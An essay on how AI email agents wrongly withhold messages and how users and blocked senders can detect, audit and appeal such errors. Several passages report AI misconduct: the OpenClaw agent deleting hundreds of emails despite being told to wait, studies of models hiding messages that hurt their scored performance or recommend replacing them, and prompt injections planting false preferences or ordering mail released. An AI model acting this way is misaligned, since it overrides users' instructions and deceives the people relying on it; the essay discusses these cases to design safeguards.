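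Unlike the test models, agents also have information about their own users. One customer's agent may find an email asking for the quote, while another's finds nothing. This should make their decisions less alike, particularly for mail that users have requested. It will probably help less with a stranger's first message, such as a job application, because the agents have little to go on except the text and the sender's reputation. The studies give good reason to expect agents to share mistakes about such messages, but they don't show how often this would happen.

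#### Does exclusion really increase?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people have exaggerated the danger of firms sharing an algorithm. Raghavan had helped start the debate five years earlier. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when they do, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because the first firm's runner-up can be the next firm's first choice.

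They accept that the argument fails if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Many email filters also use a fixed threshold. Delivering one genuine message doesn't take another's place in the inbox, so a mistake shared across filters can block a sender everywhere without letting anyone else in.

The argument does apply to a morning brief with room for only five items, where leaving out the plumber makes room for something else. It also applies to the plumbing trade as a whole, because the customer will still hire someone and another plumber gets the work. That's a fair reason not to count the whole price of the lost job as a loss to society, but it doesn't help a plumber who keeps losing work because of the same false score.

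Hedden and Raghavan also point out that mistakes in shared algorithms may be easier to find and fix. If ten agents hide the plumber's quotes because they all rely on one bad score, correcting that score restores the plumber to all ten customers, whereas ten unrelated mistakes would each need their own correction. But somebody has to find the bad score first, so the makers of shared models and feeds should look for such mistakes rather than leave each user to deal with them.

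### How much process is worth its cost?

Judge Friendly's list of what a fair hearing might include gives an idea of how far procedure can go. The list is roughly in order of importance and starts with an unbiased tribunal, notice and a chance to answer. It then adds the rights to call witnesses, know the opposing evidence, cross-examine witnesses and get a decision based only on the evidence presented. It also includes a lawyer, a record of the evidence and written reasons.

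Friendly didn't think every case needed all of these protections, and a blocked plumbing quote doesn't warrant cross-examination. But some protections are much easier for software to provide than for a court. An agent can easily save the evidence it used and a short reason for each block. An unbiased reviewer is harder to provide, especially if the reviewer uses the same model as the agent.

US courts usually decide how much procedure the government owes by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written evidence. He could reply in writing, and could get a full hearing later with back pay if he won, but he argued that the hearing should come first. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

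- how much the decision matters to the person it affects;
- how likely the existing procedure is to get it wrong, and how much another safeguard would help;
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

For a private filter, the last factor would cover the company's costs and the user's interest in avoiding spam and scams.

Judge Richard Posner read the test as a comparison of costs and benefits. On this reading, a safeguard is worth having when the chance that it corrects an error, multiplied by the loss it would avoid, is greater than its cost. He applied the test in *Van Harken v. Chicago* (1997), which held that the city didn't have to bring in the ticketing police officer every time a driver contested a parking ticket.

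#### A worked example

Suppose one block in 400 is wrong, and each wrongful block costs the user and sender a combined $50. Both figures are assumed, since nobody has measured either for AI agents. A check that caught every error would save $50 in every 400 blocks, or $0.125 per block.

That isn't enough to pay for human review. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour costs 12.5 cents every 22.5 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the message, let alone find out whether the customer asked for it. A second automated check might cost a cent, so it looks like a bargain, but it won't catch every mistake. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models make the same one:

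```
both wrong = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two models' error rates, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the errors are independent. Suppose each model wrongly hides 1% of legitimate messages. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers. At that level, the second model would repeat about 26% of the first one's mistakes. At the nine judges' average of 0.39, it would repeat about 40%.

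The second check would therefore catch between 60% and 74% of the wrongful blocks and be worth about 7.5 to 9 cents per block, still well above a cent. Asking the same model the same question again would be worth much less, because it would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

The check can also do harm by releasing messages that the agent was right to hide. Suppose it releases four unwanted advertisements in every 400 blocks, and each wastes five cents' worth of the user's time. That costs the user 20 cents, against a benefit of at least $30. But if it releases a single scam that costs the user more than $37, it does more harm than good. A second check therefore makes more sense for suspected advertising than for suspected phishing.

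The answer also depends on the size of the loss. If a typical wrongful block costs $400, the price of the plumber's job, and one block in 400 is wrong, a perfect check would be worth $1 per block. Human review can be worthwhile if it concentrates on doubtful cases. If a review costs $1 and catching a wrongful block prevents a $50 loss, review pays for itself when more than one in 50 of the blocks it covers is wrong.

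A company that runs a filter may not do this calculation fairly. It pays for the checks, while its users and the people who write to them bear most of the losses. If it counts only the complaints it receives, it will spend too little on preventing mistakes that nobody notices.

#### One correction, many cases

Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) explains why weighing costs and benefits one case at a time can give the wrong answer for automated systems. In one of her examples, Colorado's public benefits system, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Investigating the software might look too expensive compared with one family's lost benefits, but correcting a faulty rule helps everyone it would otherwise affect.

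The same reasoning makes human review affordable for some email blocks. If a false score leads agents to hide 1,000 quotes at a cost of $50 each, the total loss is $50,000, enough to justify paying someone to spend a week on it. A person can't review every block made by an agent that serves one user, but someone should investigate credible signs of error in a model, rule or reputation feed that many agents share, even if each block did little harm.

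Citron also wanted automated systems to keep audit trails and officials to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision. She worried that people trust computers too readily. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's verdict of "spam, 98% certain" may approve it without properly checking, which would waste the money spent on the review.

### Is fairness only a matter of cost?

The calculation leaves out values that many people care about, such as dignity and equality. In an article published the same year as *Mathews*, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that the Supreme Court had neglected these values and treated procedure mainly as a way to avoid mistakes. People often want an explanation even when it won't change the result. An applicant who writes to an employer and hears nothing may reasonably feel that nobody thought them worth answering.

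This objection has less force for email than for disability benefits. According to the dissent, Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after the government stopped paying him, while an unanswered email is usually a much smaller slight. People ignored each other's letters long before there were AI agents, and a spammer who sends a million messages can't expect an explanation for each one. Dignity is a better argument for giving reasons when a shared verdict blocks the sender from reaching many people, or when the sender is writing about something as important as a job.

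A bigger problem with the cost-benefit rule is that it can treat people unequally. Dollar losses tend to be larger for people with more money, so the rule could give more weight to a consultant's loss of a $5,000 contract than to a cleaner's loss of a $50 job, even if the cleaner needs the work more. Average error rates can also hide mistakes that fall mainly on one group.

An earlier analysis by pymetrics' researchers combined all applications screened by its hiring algorithms and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of them. A filter could likewise wrongly hide very little mail overall, yet wrongly hide a lot of the mail sent by people whose English resembles a scammer's. So a low average error rate isn't enough to show that a filter treats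 senders fairly.

Better testing could find some of these problems, but Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in "The Right to Contest AI" (2021) that people also need an individual right to challenge important automated decisions. Most American proposals at the time focused on checking systems in advance or as a whole. Such checks can show that a filter works well for plumbers in general but miss what went wrong with this plumber's quote.

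Kaminski and Urban distinguish between creating such a right through precise rules for the procedure, such as a deadline for replies, and through a general standard, such as a reasonable opportunity to object. They also distinguish laws that cover only procedure from laws that say what outcome the person is entitled to. For a small claim like the plumber's, precise rules seem better, because arguing over what counts as "reasonable" could easily cost more than the quote was worth.

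The right should also cover the outcome. A company could acknowledge every complaint within two days, give a reason each time, and never release a message. A complaint process needs a test for when the sender should win, and the user's rules provide one. If the customer asked for the quote, the agent should show it to them.

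## How can users find messages their agent wrongly withheld?

Users can't complain about messages they don't know exist, so someone has to search for the ones the agent wrongly withheld. The number of these errors depends on the agent's confidence threshold for hiding a message.

### How sure should the agent be?

An agent can make two mistakes with a stranger's message. It can hide a message the user wanted, which costs F, or show one the user didn't want, which costs M. If p is the probability that the message is unwanted, then:

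```
expected cost of withholding = (1 − p) × F
expected cost of showing     = p × M

withhold only if p > F / (F + M)
```

The last line follows because the agent should withhold a message only when doing so has a lower expected harm than showing it. If losing one wanted message is as bad for a user as reading 50 sales pitches, F is 50 times M and the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%, so the agent should still show a message it is 97% sure is junk.

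This rule is much older than AI agents. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, used it to test a filter that learned from examples of spam. For a filter that deletes what it blocks, they set the threshold at 99.9%, which treats losing one legitimate message as equivalent to letting 999 spam messages through. For a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they thought 90% was reasonable because the sender can repair the mistake. They added that even 50% can be acceptable if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work.

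So a safeguard that makes mistakes easier to fix also justifies hiding more mail, but only if it works. Suppose the agent quarantines messages, and the user rescues half of the wanted ones in time. F falls by half, and the threshold falls from 98% to about 96%. If the user never opens the quarantine, F stays the same, and an agent using the lower threshold will lose more wanted mail.

M varies too. Showing an advertisement wastes a few seconds, but showing a phishing email costs $10 on average if one in 100 tricks the user out of $1,000. With F at $50, the threshold for suspected phishing would be about 83%, far below the threshold for suspected advertising.

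All of this assumes the agent's probabilities are accurate. If only 90% of the messages it rates 98% likely to be junk are actually junk, the threshold gives much less protection than it appears to.

### How much checking would it take?

Suppose 60 messages a day arrive from senders the agent doesn't know, and the user would want six of them. The agent stops 98% of the unwanted messages and 2% of the wanted ones. These rates are assumptions, although the phishing filter PiMRef wrongly flagged 0.81% of legitimate mail on an easier question. An average day looks like this:

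| | Shown | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 5.88 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Unwanted | 1.08 | 52.92 | 54 |
| Total | 6.96 | 53.04 | 60 |

The user reads seven messages instead of 60, but the agent also hides a wanted message 44 times a year.

Only about 0.23% of the withheld messages are mistakes, so checking at random is a slow way to find one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the user would have to read about 1,300 withheld messages, which is everything the agent withholds in 25 days. A user who checked ten a week would need two and a half years.

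A smaller check that finds no mistakes gives little assurance that the agent is accurate. A user who looked at 100 random messages would find no mistakes about 80% of the time. If the agent made five times as many mistakes, withholding 219 wanted messages a year, about a third of such checks would still find none.

Reading everything would mean going through more than 19,000 messages a year. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2004) describes the programmer Paul Graham's argument that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because the user then has to go back to checking the spam folder.

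It makes more sense to check the messages the agent was least sure about. Say that five of the 53 messages it hides each day each have a 1.6% chance of being wanted, while the rest are much clearer cases. Over a year, those daily five would include about 29 of the 44 mistakes. The user could find them by checking around 1,800 messages, a tenth of the total, and reading five subject lines a day is bearable.

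The agent should rank withheld messages by expected loss, which is the chance that a message is genuine multiplied by what the user would lose by missing it. A possible quote with a 1.5% chance of being genuine and a value of $50 has an expected loss of 75 cents. A possible court notice with only a 0.1% chance of being genuine has an expected loss of $10 if missing it would cost the user $10,000. The agent should put the court notice at the top of the list, even though it is more confident that the notice is fake.

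Neither kind of sorting helps when the agent is confidently wrong about a message that looks trivial. Random checks are still useful for finding these mistakes, and the agent's maker can run them much faster than a user can. If 1,300 consenting users each judged one withheld message, the company would have its sample in a day. It would learn how well the agent performs on average, but not for any particular user.

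### Keeping the message

None of these checks can recover a message that the agent has deleted. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

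The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working memory, and the compressed version left out her instruction. If that's right, a better-worded instruction might not have saved her mail, but removing the agent's permission to delete would have.

A Florida law firm missed the deadline for an appeal because of a simpler filter. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), a trial court had ordered a public utility to pay the other side's legal fees, which Logikcull's *Faulty Spam Filter Costs Firm $394,000* puts at $393,624. The court clerk emailed the order to the utility's lawyers, Odom & Barlow, at 7:28 p.m. on 20 March 2014. The firm said it never saw the order. It found out after the deadline, when the other side asked why nobody had paid.

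Odom & Barlow had set its server to delete suspected spam permanently and without an alert. Its IT consultant had warned that the built-in filter was very unreliable and suggested hiring a specialist company, but the firm didn't want to spend the money. It had also turned off the server's email logs to save disk space, and it kept no backups. So nobody could prove what had happened to the order, although the clerk's records showed that the firm's server had accepted it.

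The utility asked for another chance to appeal and was refused, so it lost its appeal because of a filter its law firm had chosen. The appeals court held that the trial judge could find a "conscious decision to use a defective email system without any safeguards or oversight", which isn't the kind of mistake that courts excuse. It treated the server's acceptance of the email like the delivery of a letter to the firm's mailbox.

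Lawyers have stricter duties than most people, so a court might be more lenient with a homeowner whose agent hid a letter. Quarantine alone might not have protected the firm, because someone would still have had to check it. The judges cited an earlier case in which a court refused to excuse a lawyer whose settings had sent court notices to the spam folder.

Many people rarely or never check their spam folders for wrongly filtered messages. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) reports that 51% of American email users checked theirs at least once in a while, while 46% did so almost never or not at all. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll in which 12% never checked for wrongly filtered mail and 26% did so only occasionally. Those respondents were probably more careful than most people, since they read a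 security publication. MediaPost covered a survey by the email company ZeroBounce, which found that 14% of consumers never look and 25% look a few times a year.

The first two surveys are nearly 20 years old, and none of the surveys covered AI agents. People who trust an agent to understand their mail may check even less. Checking has also become harder. Kafasis (2026) points out in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox* that a long, well-written email from a stranger used to be worth a look because it took effort to write, but AI can now produce one in seconds.

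Short retention periods can make occasional checks of withheld messages useless. A sample policy from Nylas keeps ordinary mail for 90 days but spam for only 14, so someone who checked every few months would find most of the messages the agent had hidden already deleted. Since storage is cheap, it seems better to keep quarantined messages from unknown senders as long as inbox mail, unless they are dangerous.

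### Logs and lists of what the agent hid

A log helps the user work out why a message disappeared. For every message it judges, Nylas records what information it checked against its rules, which rules matched and what it then did. With a record like this, the customer could see that a rule against "sales" had caught the plumber's quote, and correct the rule.

A log with no errors doesn't show that the agent chose the right messages. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 206 email and calendar tasks in an invented office mailbox. The best agent completed only 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its operations ran without an error. It could run a search that worked but looked for the wrong messages, or apply a filter that covered only some of the right ones. The models tested are older than those today's agents use, so the success rate is probably out of date,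 but a log entry such as "archived 14 messages: success" still doesn't show that the agent archived the right 14.

Most users won't read a log. A daily digest of withheld messages is easier to use, but one that lists 53 messages is too long. The agent could list the five most doubtful or important messages and group the rest, for example as "31 software pitches, 12 loan offers, 5 others". The totals should add up to the number of messages that arrived.

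Even a digest can leave things out, particularly if the agent keeps it short to suit the user's apparent preference. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how five models with stored notes about the user answered 100 everyday questions. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to include a warning about carbon monoxide.

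Cahyono then added one line to the stored notes saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. The share of answers that missed something critical rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers that missed something gave no sign of the omission. A short answer could still be safe, since Gemini, with the same note in its memory, once answered the generator question in 23 words and included a safety warning.

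Telling the models to flag omissions exposed most of them but corrected few. In a harder version of the test, Gemini still missed something critical in 58% of its answers, down from 68%. Four of the five models restored more of the missing content when they first listed what the user had to know, without seeing the notes about the user, and then wrote the answer. An agent writing a morning brief could likewise choose the important messages before applying any preference for brevity. Cahyono tested answers to questions rather than summaries of email, so the size of the effect may differ.

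An outsider can also plant a false preference in an agent's memory. When a web page or forwarded email contained a line addressed to AI assistants, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always saved a preference for very short answers without warnings, as if the user had asked for it. After reading the web page, Gemini left out something critical in 93% of later answers and DeepSeek in 84%. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 weren't affected. One malicious email could change what a vulnerable agent shows its user for months, and the log of withheld messages might only record that the agent had followed the user's preferences. Users therefore need a list of their stored preferences that shows where each one came from.

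### Geoff Cox's school-email bot

The message may also never reach the point where the agent makes a decision. Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle with two children at two schools, built a bot that reads their school messages and sends him and his wife a digest each afternoon. By Cox's own figures, reported in *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026), the bot replaced more than 30 school emails a week, plus messages in an app called TalkingPoints, with about seven emails a week. He estimates that it saves him 30 to 45 minutes of reading.

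On 10 October the bot's weekly email left out everything from TalkingPoints without mentioning it. The email looked complete, so a parent couldn't have told from it that teachers' messages were missing. A log of withheld messages wouldn't have helped, because the bot had never looked at them.

Cox now requires the bot to check TalkingPoints on every run and to put a warning at the top of the digest if it can't. Five days later, that rule led the bot to report wrongly that the app had signed it out, so it now has to confirm a sign-out by trying to open a page that only a signed-in user can reach.

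He turns other failures into written rules too, and he has automated checks for several of them. The bot can read his Gmail but can't change anything, it sends mail only from its own account, and it never replies to the schools. Five of its first 44 digests were corrections or second versions, which is a lot, but at least someone noticed the problems and fixed them.

Two of his rules could hide mistakes. The bot drops any item it can't trace to a source, which prevents it from inventing a school trip but might remove a real one. It also sends nothing on days without new messages, so a parent who hears nothing can't tell a quiet day from a broken bot. A one-line email such as "checked both sources, nothing new" would fix that. None of these rules would catch an email that the bot read and wrongly judged unimportant.

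An agent could keep a doubtful but important message in the digest until the user dismisses it, in case they skip a day's email. job.blog's *School communication is too much, so my AI does it* (2026) describes an assistant that repeats an overdue item until one of the parents replies that it's done. Before setting it up, the parent, who has seven school WhatsApp groups, had twice in one term found out about something on the morning it was due.

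### Narrow blocks and protected senders

Narrow, temporary blocks can limit the number of messages an agent wrongly withholds, which is sometimes easier than finding them. If a user's agent gets one unwanted pitch from a university address, it can block only that address, whereas the newsletter bot blocked a whole domain. The block could also expire after a few months, as RFC 6471 recommends for blocklist entries. Spammers can get around narrow blocks by changing addresses, and an expiry date would let a stalker's messages through again, so users should be able to widen a block or make it permanent.

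Preferences that the agent has only inferred should expire sooner, because people change their minds. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) includes an invented test case about a businesswoman called Paula. Three times, she turns on strict email sorting after missing or nearly missing a financial message, then returns to an unfiltered inbox once the crisis passes. The agent should notice this pattern and ask whether she'd accept a light, permanent watch on financial messages. It would fail the test if it left strict sorting on indefinitely.

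Paula also forbids the agent from ever filtering messages about her child's tuition and financial aid. Other users might protect mail from courts, doctors and banks. The threshold rule supports these exceptions. If missing a message costs $10,000 and glancing at it costs five cents, the agent would have to be 99.9995% sure before hiding it. No agent can justify that much confidence, so a fixed rule to show these messages makes more sense than another score.

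Scammers often pretend to be banks and courts, so the protection should depend on where a message comes from, such as a domain the user's bank has used before, rather than on the displayed sender name. This would leave out messages from a new specialist whose clinic sends appointments through a booking company. The agent could put such messages at the top of the digest with a warning and disable their links, which is safer than hiding them or treating them as genuine.

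No list of protected categories would include the plumber, and the categories can also become too broad. A school that sends 30 messages a week would fill the inbox again if the agent had to show each one in full, so the agent should be allowed to summarise protected mail but not omit it.

### Asking a second model

A second model can reread doubtful messages before the agent hides them. This catches errors of judgement, such as mistaking a requested quote for an advertisement. The second check takes little enough computing to be worthwhile for suspected advertising, even though it would repeat some of the first model's mistakes.

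Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find these shared mistakes. With users' consent, an agent's maker could build such a set from messages those users had released from quarantine.

How the second model gets the message probably matters too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes between review in the same conversation, review in a fresh one, and review by a different model. A reviewer that first reads "this is a sales pitch" may simply agree, so it seems better to give the reviewer only the message, the user's rules and any earlier correspondence.

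A separate reviewer is most valuable if the agent hides mail on purpose. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six models sort invented inboxes of 20 messages for a product manager. The models' instructions included a hint that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints or a competitor's product, would count against their performance. The researchers measured how much more often each model withheld these messages than others the manager should have seen.

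When the instructions also permitted manipulation, the gap was 25 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 72 for Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 in between. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no gap in nearly every version of the test, and GPT-5.5 showed almost none. Llama still had a gap of about 20 points when instructed never to let the topic affect how it handled a message.

The instructions in this test were unusually blunt, and a company that wrote anything like them would be taking a legal risk. But an agent might have its own reasons to hide a message. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which a colleague emails the user to recommend replacing their AI email assistant with a better one. The assistant has to mark the email as "read" or "ignore". To see whether it is protecting itself,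 the researchers compare its choice with the one it makes when the colleague recommends replacing a Slack assistant instead.

A reviewer that runs on the same instructions as the agent could hide the same messages, so it should get its instructions from the user and preferably come from a different company. But then a second company reads the user's mail. A user who doesn't want that could limit the review to the few messages the agent was least sure about, but a disloyal agent might not report its doubts.

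### Undoing a mistake and fixing the rule

Suppose the customer finds the plumber's quote in the digest. One tap should move it to the inbox and show the rule or preference that blocked it, along with a suggested change, such as "show replies from anyone I've asked for a price". Without a change, the agent will probably hide the next quote too. The agent could then search the quarantine for other messages that the old rule wrongly blocked.

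The agent can easily learn the wrong lesson. If it concludes that the customer now likes hearing from tradespeople, the inbox will fill with their advertisements. Before changing the rule, it could test the new version on last month's mail and report how many more messages would have got through. Cox does something similar with 185 automated tests, which run whenever he changes one of his bots. Suspected phishing needs an extra step, because a scammer may talk the user into releasing the message.

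The correction also has to last. After OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails, it told her that it had saved a hard rule to get her approval first. But it had already lost an earlier instruction to do this, and an agent could overlook a saved note too. A rule is more reliable if ordinary software enforces it outside the model, for example through a permission or a mail filter.

The agent can also look for messages that should have arrived. In the *Emerald Coast* case, the opposing lawyers had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks because they knew an order was coming. The appeals court thought the same routine would have warned Odom & Barlow in time. An agent that knows its user has asked a plumber for a quote could search the quarantine after two days without a reply, then suggest a phone call if it finds nothing. This would catch many of the most serious mistakes with almost no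 effort from the user. These checks can't help with a message the user had no reason to expect, such as a job offer from a stranger or a letter from a lost relative, because only the sender knows it exists.

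## How can blocked senders appeal without helping spammers?

The sender may be the only person who knows a message went missing, so some mistakes will be found only if senders can report them. But most of what an agent hides is junk, and spammers can also use anything that helps honest senders object.

Few agents seem to offer senders any way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Forty clearly showed how the agents used tools, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have unpublished procedures, though senders can't use procedures they don't know about. However, under a British government principle quoted in *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms*, "impacted third parties", as well as users, should be able to contest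 AI decisions where appropriate.

### Should the agent tell the sender?

A plumber whose message is blocked without notice will usually assume that the customer isn't interested. Telling senders when they've been blocked would fix this, but it would also help spammers, who could send 1,000 versions of a pitch, see which ones bring no notice, and send those to everyone else.

Notices also reach bystanders whose addresses spammers have forged, a problem known as backscatter. Brad Templeton, who writes about spam on his website, points out that attackers can use automatic replies to flood someone's inbox. Some administrators have blocklisted sites just for sending such replies, so an agent's maker could be blocklisted for notifying blocked senders.

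The user's privacy is harder to protect. The agent in the earlier example hides 53 messages a day, five of them doubtful. If it notified only the senders of those five, it would send about 1,800 notices a year, and only 29 would go to people whose messages the user wanted. Unwanted senders would receive the rest and learn from them that the address is live.

If an agent reports every block, a sender who gets neither a notice nor a reply can conclude that the user probably saw the message and chose not to answer. Most people would rather not reveal that to a former partner or a persistent recruiter.

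Agents could accept appeals without confirming that they blocked a message. Websites handle forgotten passwords in a similar way, replying to every request with "If this address has an account, we have sent a link." A plumber who suspects a block could send a follow-up in a standard format that agents recognise, and the agent would always reply, "If a filter withheld your message, we will check it again." That reply wouldn't tell a spammer or a former partner whether they had been blocked. However, the sender has to suspect a block before appealing, and no such format exists yet.

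Blind appeals like this seem the better default for private individuals. Businesses and public offices that want to hear from strangers could turn on real notices, since they have less need for privacy and missing a legitimate message would hurt them more. Their agents could still limit notices to one per sender in a given period and send none to obvious scammers.

### Replying only to verified senders

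Email authentication with SPF, DKIM and DMARC can keep notices away from most bystanders. SPF is a public record of the servers permitted to send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a key the domain's owner publishes. DMARC then checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" address.

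The plumber's SPF record might look like this:

```
v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.99 -all
```

The record authorises one server and rejects all others. The customer's mailbox provider runs the checks when the quote arrives and adds the results to the message. The agent can then reply only if the visible domain passed.

A pass shows that the sender is allowed to use the domain, not that the sender is honest, and an SPF pass can be weak evidence even of permission. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, collected the records of 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023. About 35% of the domains with an SPF record let more than 100,000 internet addresses send mail for them, mostly because they authorised all the servers of a large provider. Another customer of that provider may then be able to send mail that passes SPF for their domain. An agent should therefore prefer a DKIM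 signature where there is one.

The test would also exclude many honest senders. Only 56.5% of the domains had an SPF record, though this overstates the problem because many domains never send email. Among the million most popular domains, 79.3% of those with a mail server had a record. The share may well be lower for small businesses outside the top million.

Having an SPF record isn't always enough, since 2.9% of the records contained errors. In 4,216 cases the owner had typed "ipv4" instead of "ip4". The web host Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14 DNS lookups when the limit is ten, so a plumber who followed its instructions exactly could still fail the check. This error affected 68,347 domains.

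These figures are more than three years old, and large mailbox providers have since become stricter, so more senders probably pass now. Some senders who fail SPF also pass DKIM, which the researchers didn't measure. But only 13.6% of the domains had published a DMARC record, so an agent that required one would exclude far more people. The agent doesn't need to require one, because it can compare the domains itself.

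Failing the test should only stop the agent from sending a notice. It shouldn't count as proof of spam, and the sender should still be able to make a blind appeal or use a web form. Email standards have moved in the same direction. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced a new version of DMARC in May. According to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*, the new version forbids servers to reject a message solely because the domain's owner asked them to reject mail that fails DMARC.

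Czybik and colleagues also emailed 111,951 operators about their errors, sending no more than one message a second to stay off blocklists. They got 300 thank-you notes and only three complaints, but two weeks later just 3.3% of the errors were gone. Most people don't seem to mind an unexpected technical notice, but few act on it quickly.

### What reasons should the sender get?

Blocked senders need to know enough to contest the block, but a detailed reason could show spammers how to get past the filter. This conflict is limited because appealing a block and evading the filter mostly require different information.

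*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates recourse, which helps someone get a better result next time, from contestability, which it defines as information a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. "We would have delivered your email if it had contained one link instead of three" is recourse. It helps a spammer, who only cares about the next message, but it doesn't help the plumber show that hiding the quote was wrong. "We took your email for unrequested advertising" supports contestability, because the plumber can reply that the customer asked for a price on Tuesday. A spammer can do almost nothing with it.

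Telling a blocked sender the general reason for the block is usually enough. An agent might give one of four reasons: unsolicited advertising, unconfirmed identity, a bad entry in a named reputation feed, or suspected harmful content. It can also safely suggest fixes that make the sender easier to hold accountable, such as repairing a broken SPF record.

The agent shouldn't give "the user doesn't want to hear from you" as a fifth ground. The user has a right to keep that private, even though it would be accurate and a sender might find it useful. When that is the reason, the agent should send nothing, or the standard answer to a blind appeal.

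General grounds for a block can become too vague to be useful. The filter's owner has some reason to let this happen, because decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them (*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026). Legal duties don't remove the problem. EU law requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons for their decisions, yet Germany's platform regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that most of the complaints it received in 2025 were about inadequate reasons or hard-to-use reporting systems. A fair test of a ground is whether an innocent sender could name a fact that would disprove it.

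### A channel that stays open

An appeal is useless if the block also stops it, as probably would have happened with the newsletter bot that blocked a sender's whole domain. Appeals therefore need a separate route, such as a form on the agent maker's website. Spammers can't use the form to advertise if it has no space for an advertisement and nothing typed into it reaches the user.

A form with fixed choices also protects the agent. A free-text appeal could carry a prompt injection, such as an order to release everything from the sender's domain. Shi and DiFranzo mention two tests of how well agents resist such attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, but it's safer not to depend on the model's resistance. The form could accept only a case number, a choice of grounds, a date and a domain name. If the reviewer needs to read the original email, it should have no tools and see only the few facts it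 needs from other mail. It would return one of three answers (release, keep or ask the user), and ordinary software would act on that answer. An attack could then release one message but couldn't forward the user's documents.

Honest senders also need to be able to find the appeal form. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal didn't know how, or didn't expect an answer.

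### When AI writes the appeals

AI can write a plausible appeal for almost nothing, so a spammer could appeal every block. AI can also increase the number of honest complaints. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* reports a rise from 2,264 cases to 3,490 and attributes part of it to AI tools that suggest the ombudsman to people who need help with the EU's administration.

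Abuse of complaint systems is already a problem on platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" on large platforms in the second half of 2025, twice as many as for repeatedly posting illegal content. Nearly all of the suspensions for complaints were on YouTube. The figures don't show how many of those complaints really were unfounded.

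#### Why bulk appeals hurt honest senders

An appeal is evidence about the message, and it's worth more if honest senders are more likely to appeal than spammers:

```
odds after appeal = odds before appeal × (h / s)
```

Here, "odds" means the odds that the user wants the message, h is the share of wanted senders who appeal when blocked, and s is the share of unwanted senders who do. Suppose a message has a 1.6% chance of being wanted, and the agent shows messages once that chance reaches about 2%. If h is 20% and s is 5%, an appeal raises the chance to about 6%, so the agent should release the message. An appeal would be enough even if wanted senders were only about a quarter more likely to appeal than unwanted ones.

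If spammers automate their appeals and s reaches 100%, the chance falls to about 0.3%. An appeal would then count against the sender. The plumber therefore has a strong interest in limits on appeals, as long as those limits fall mainly on spammers.

#### Questions, deposits and caps

Making people do some work before they appeal can screen out weak appeals surprisingly well. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. The experiment randomly assigned banned users who wanted to appeal either to the normal process or to one that first asked about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of the second group gave up, including 91% of those whose appeals used toxic language. Moderators read only 30% of that group's appeals, yet granted roughly as many as they did in the other group.

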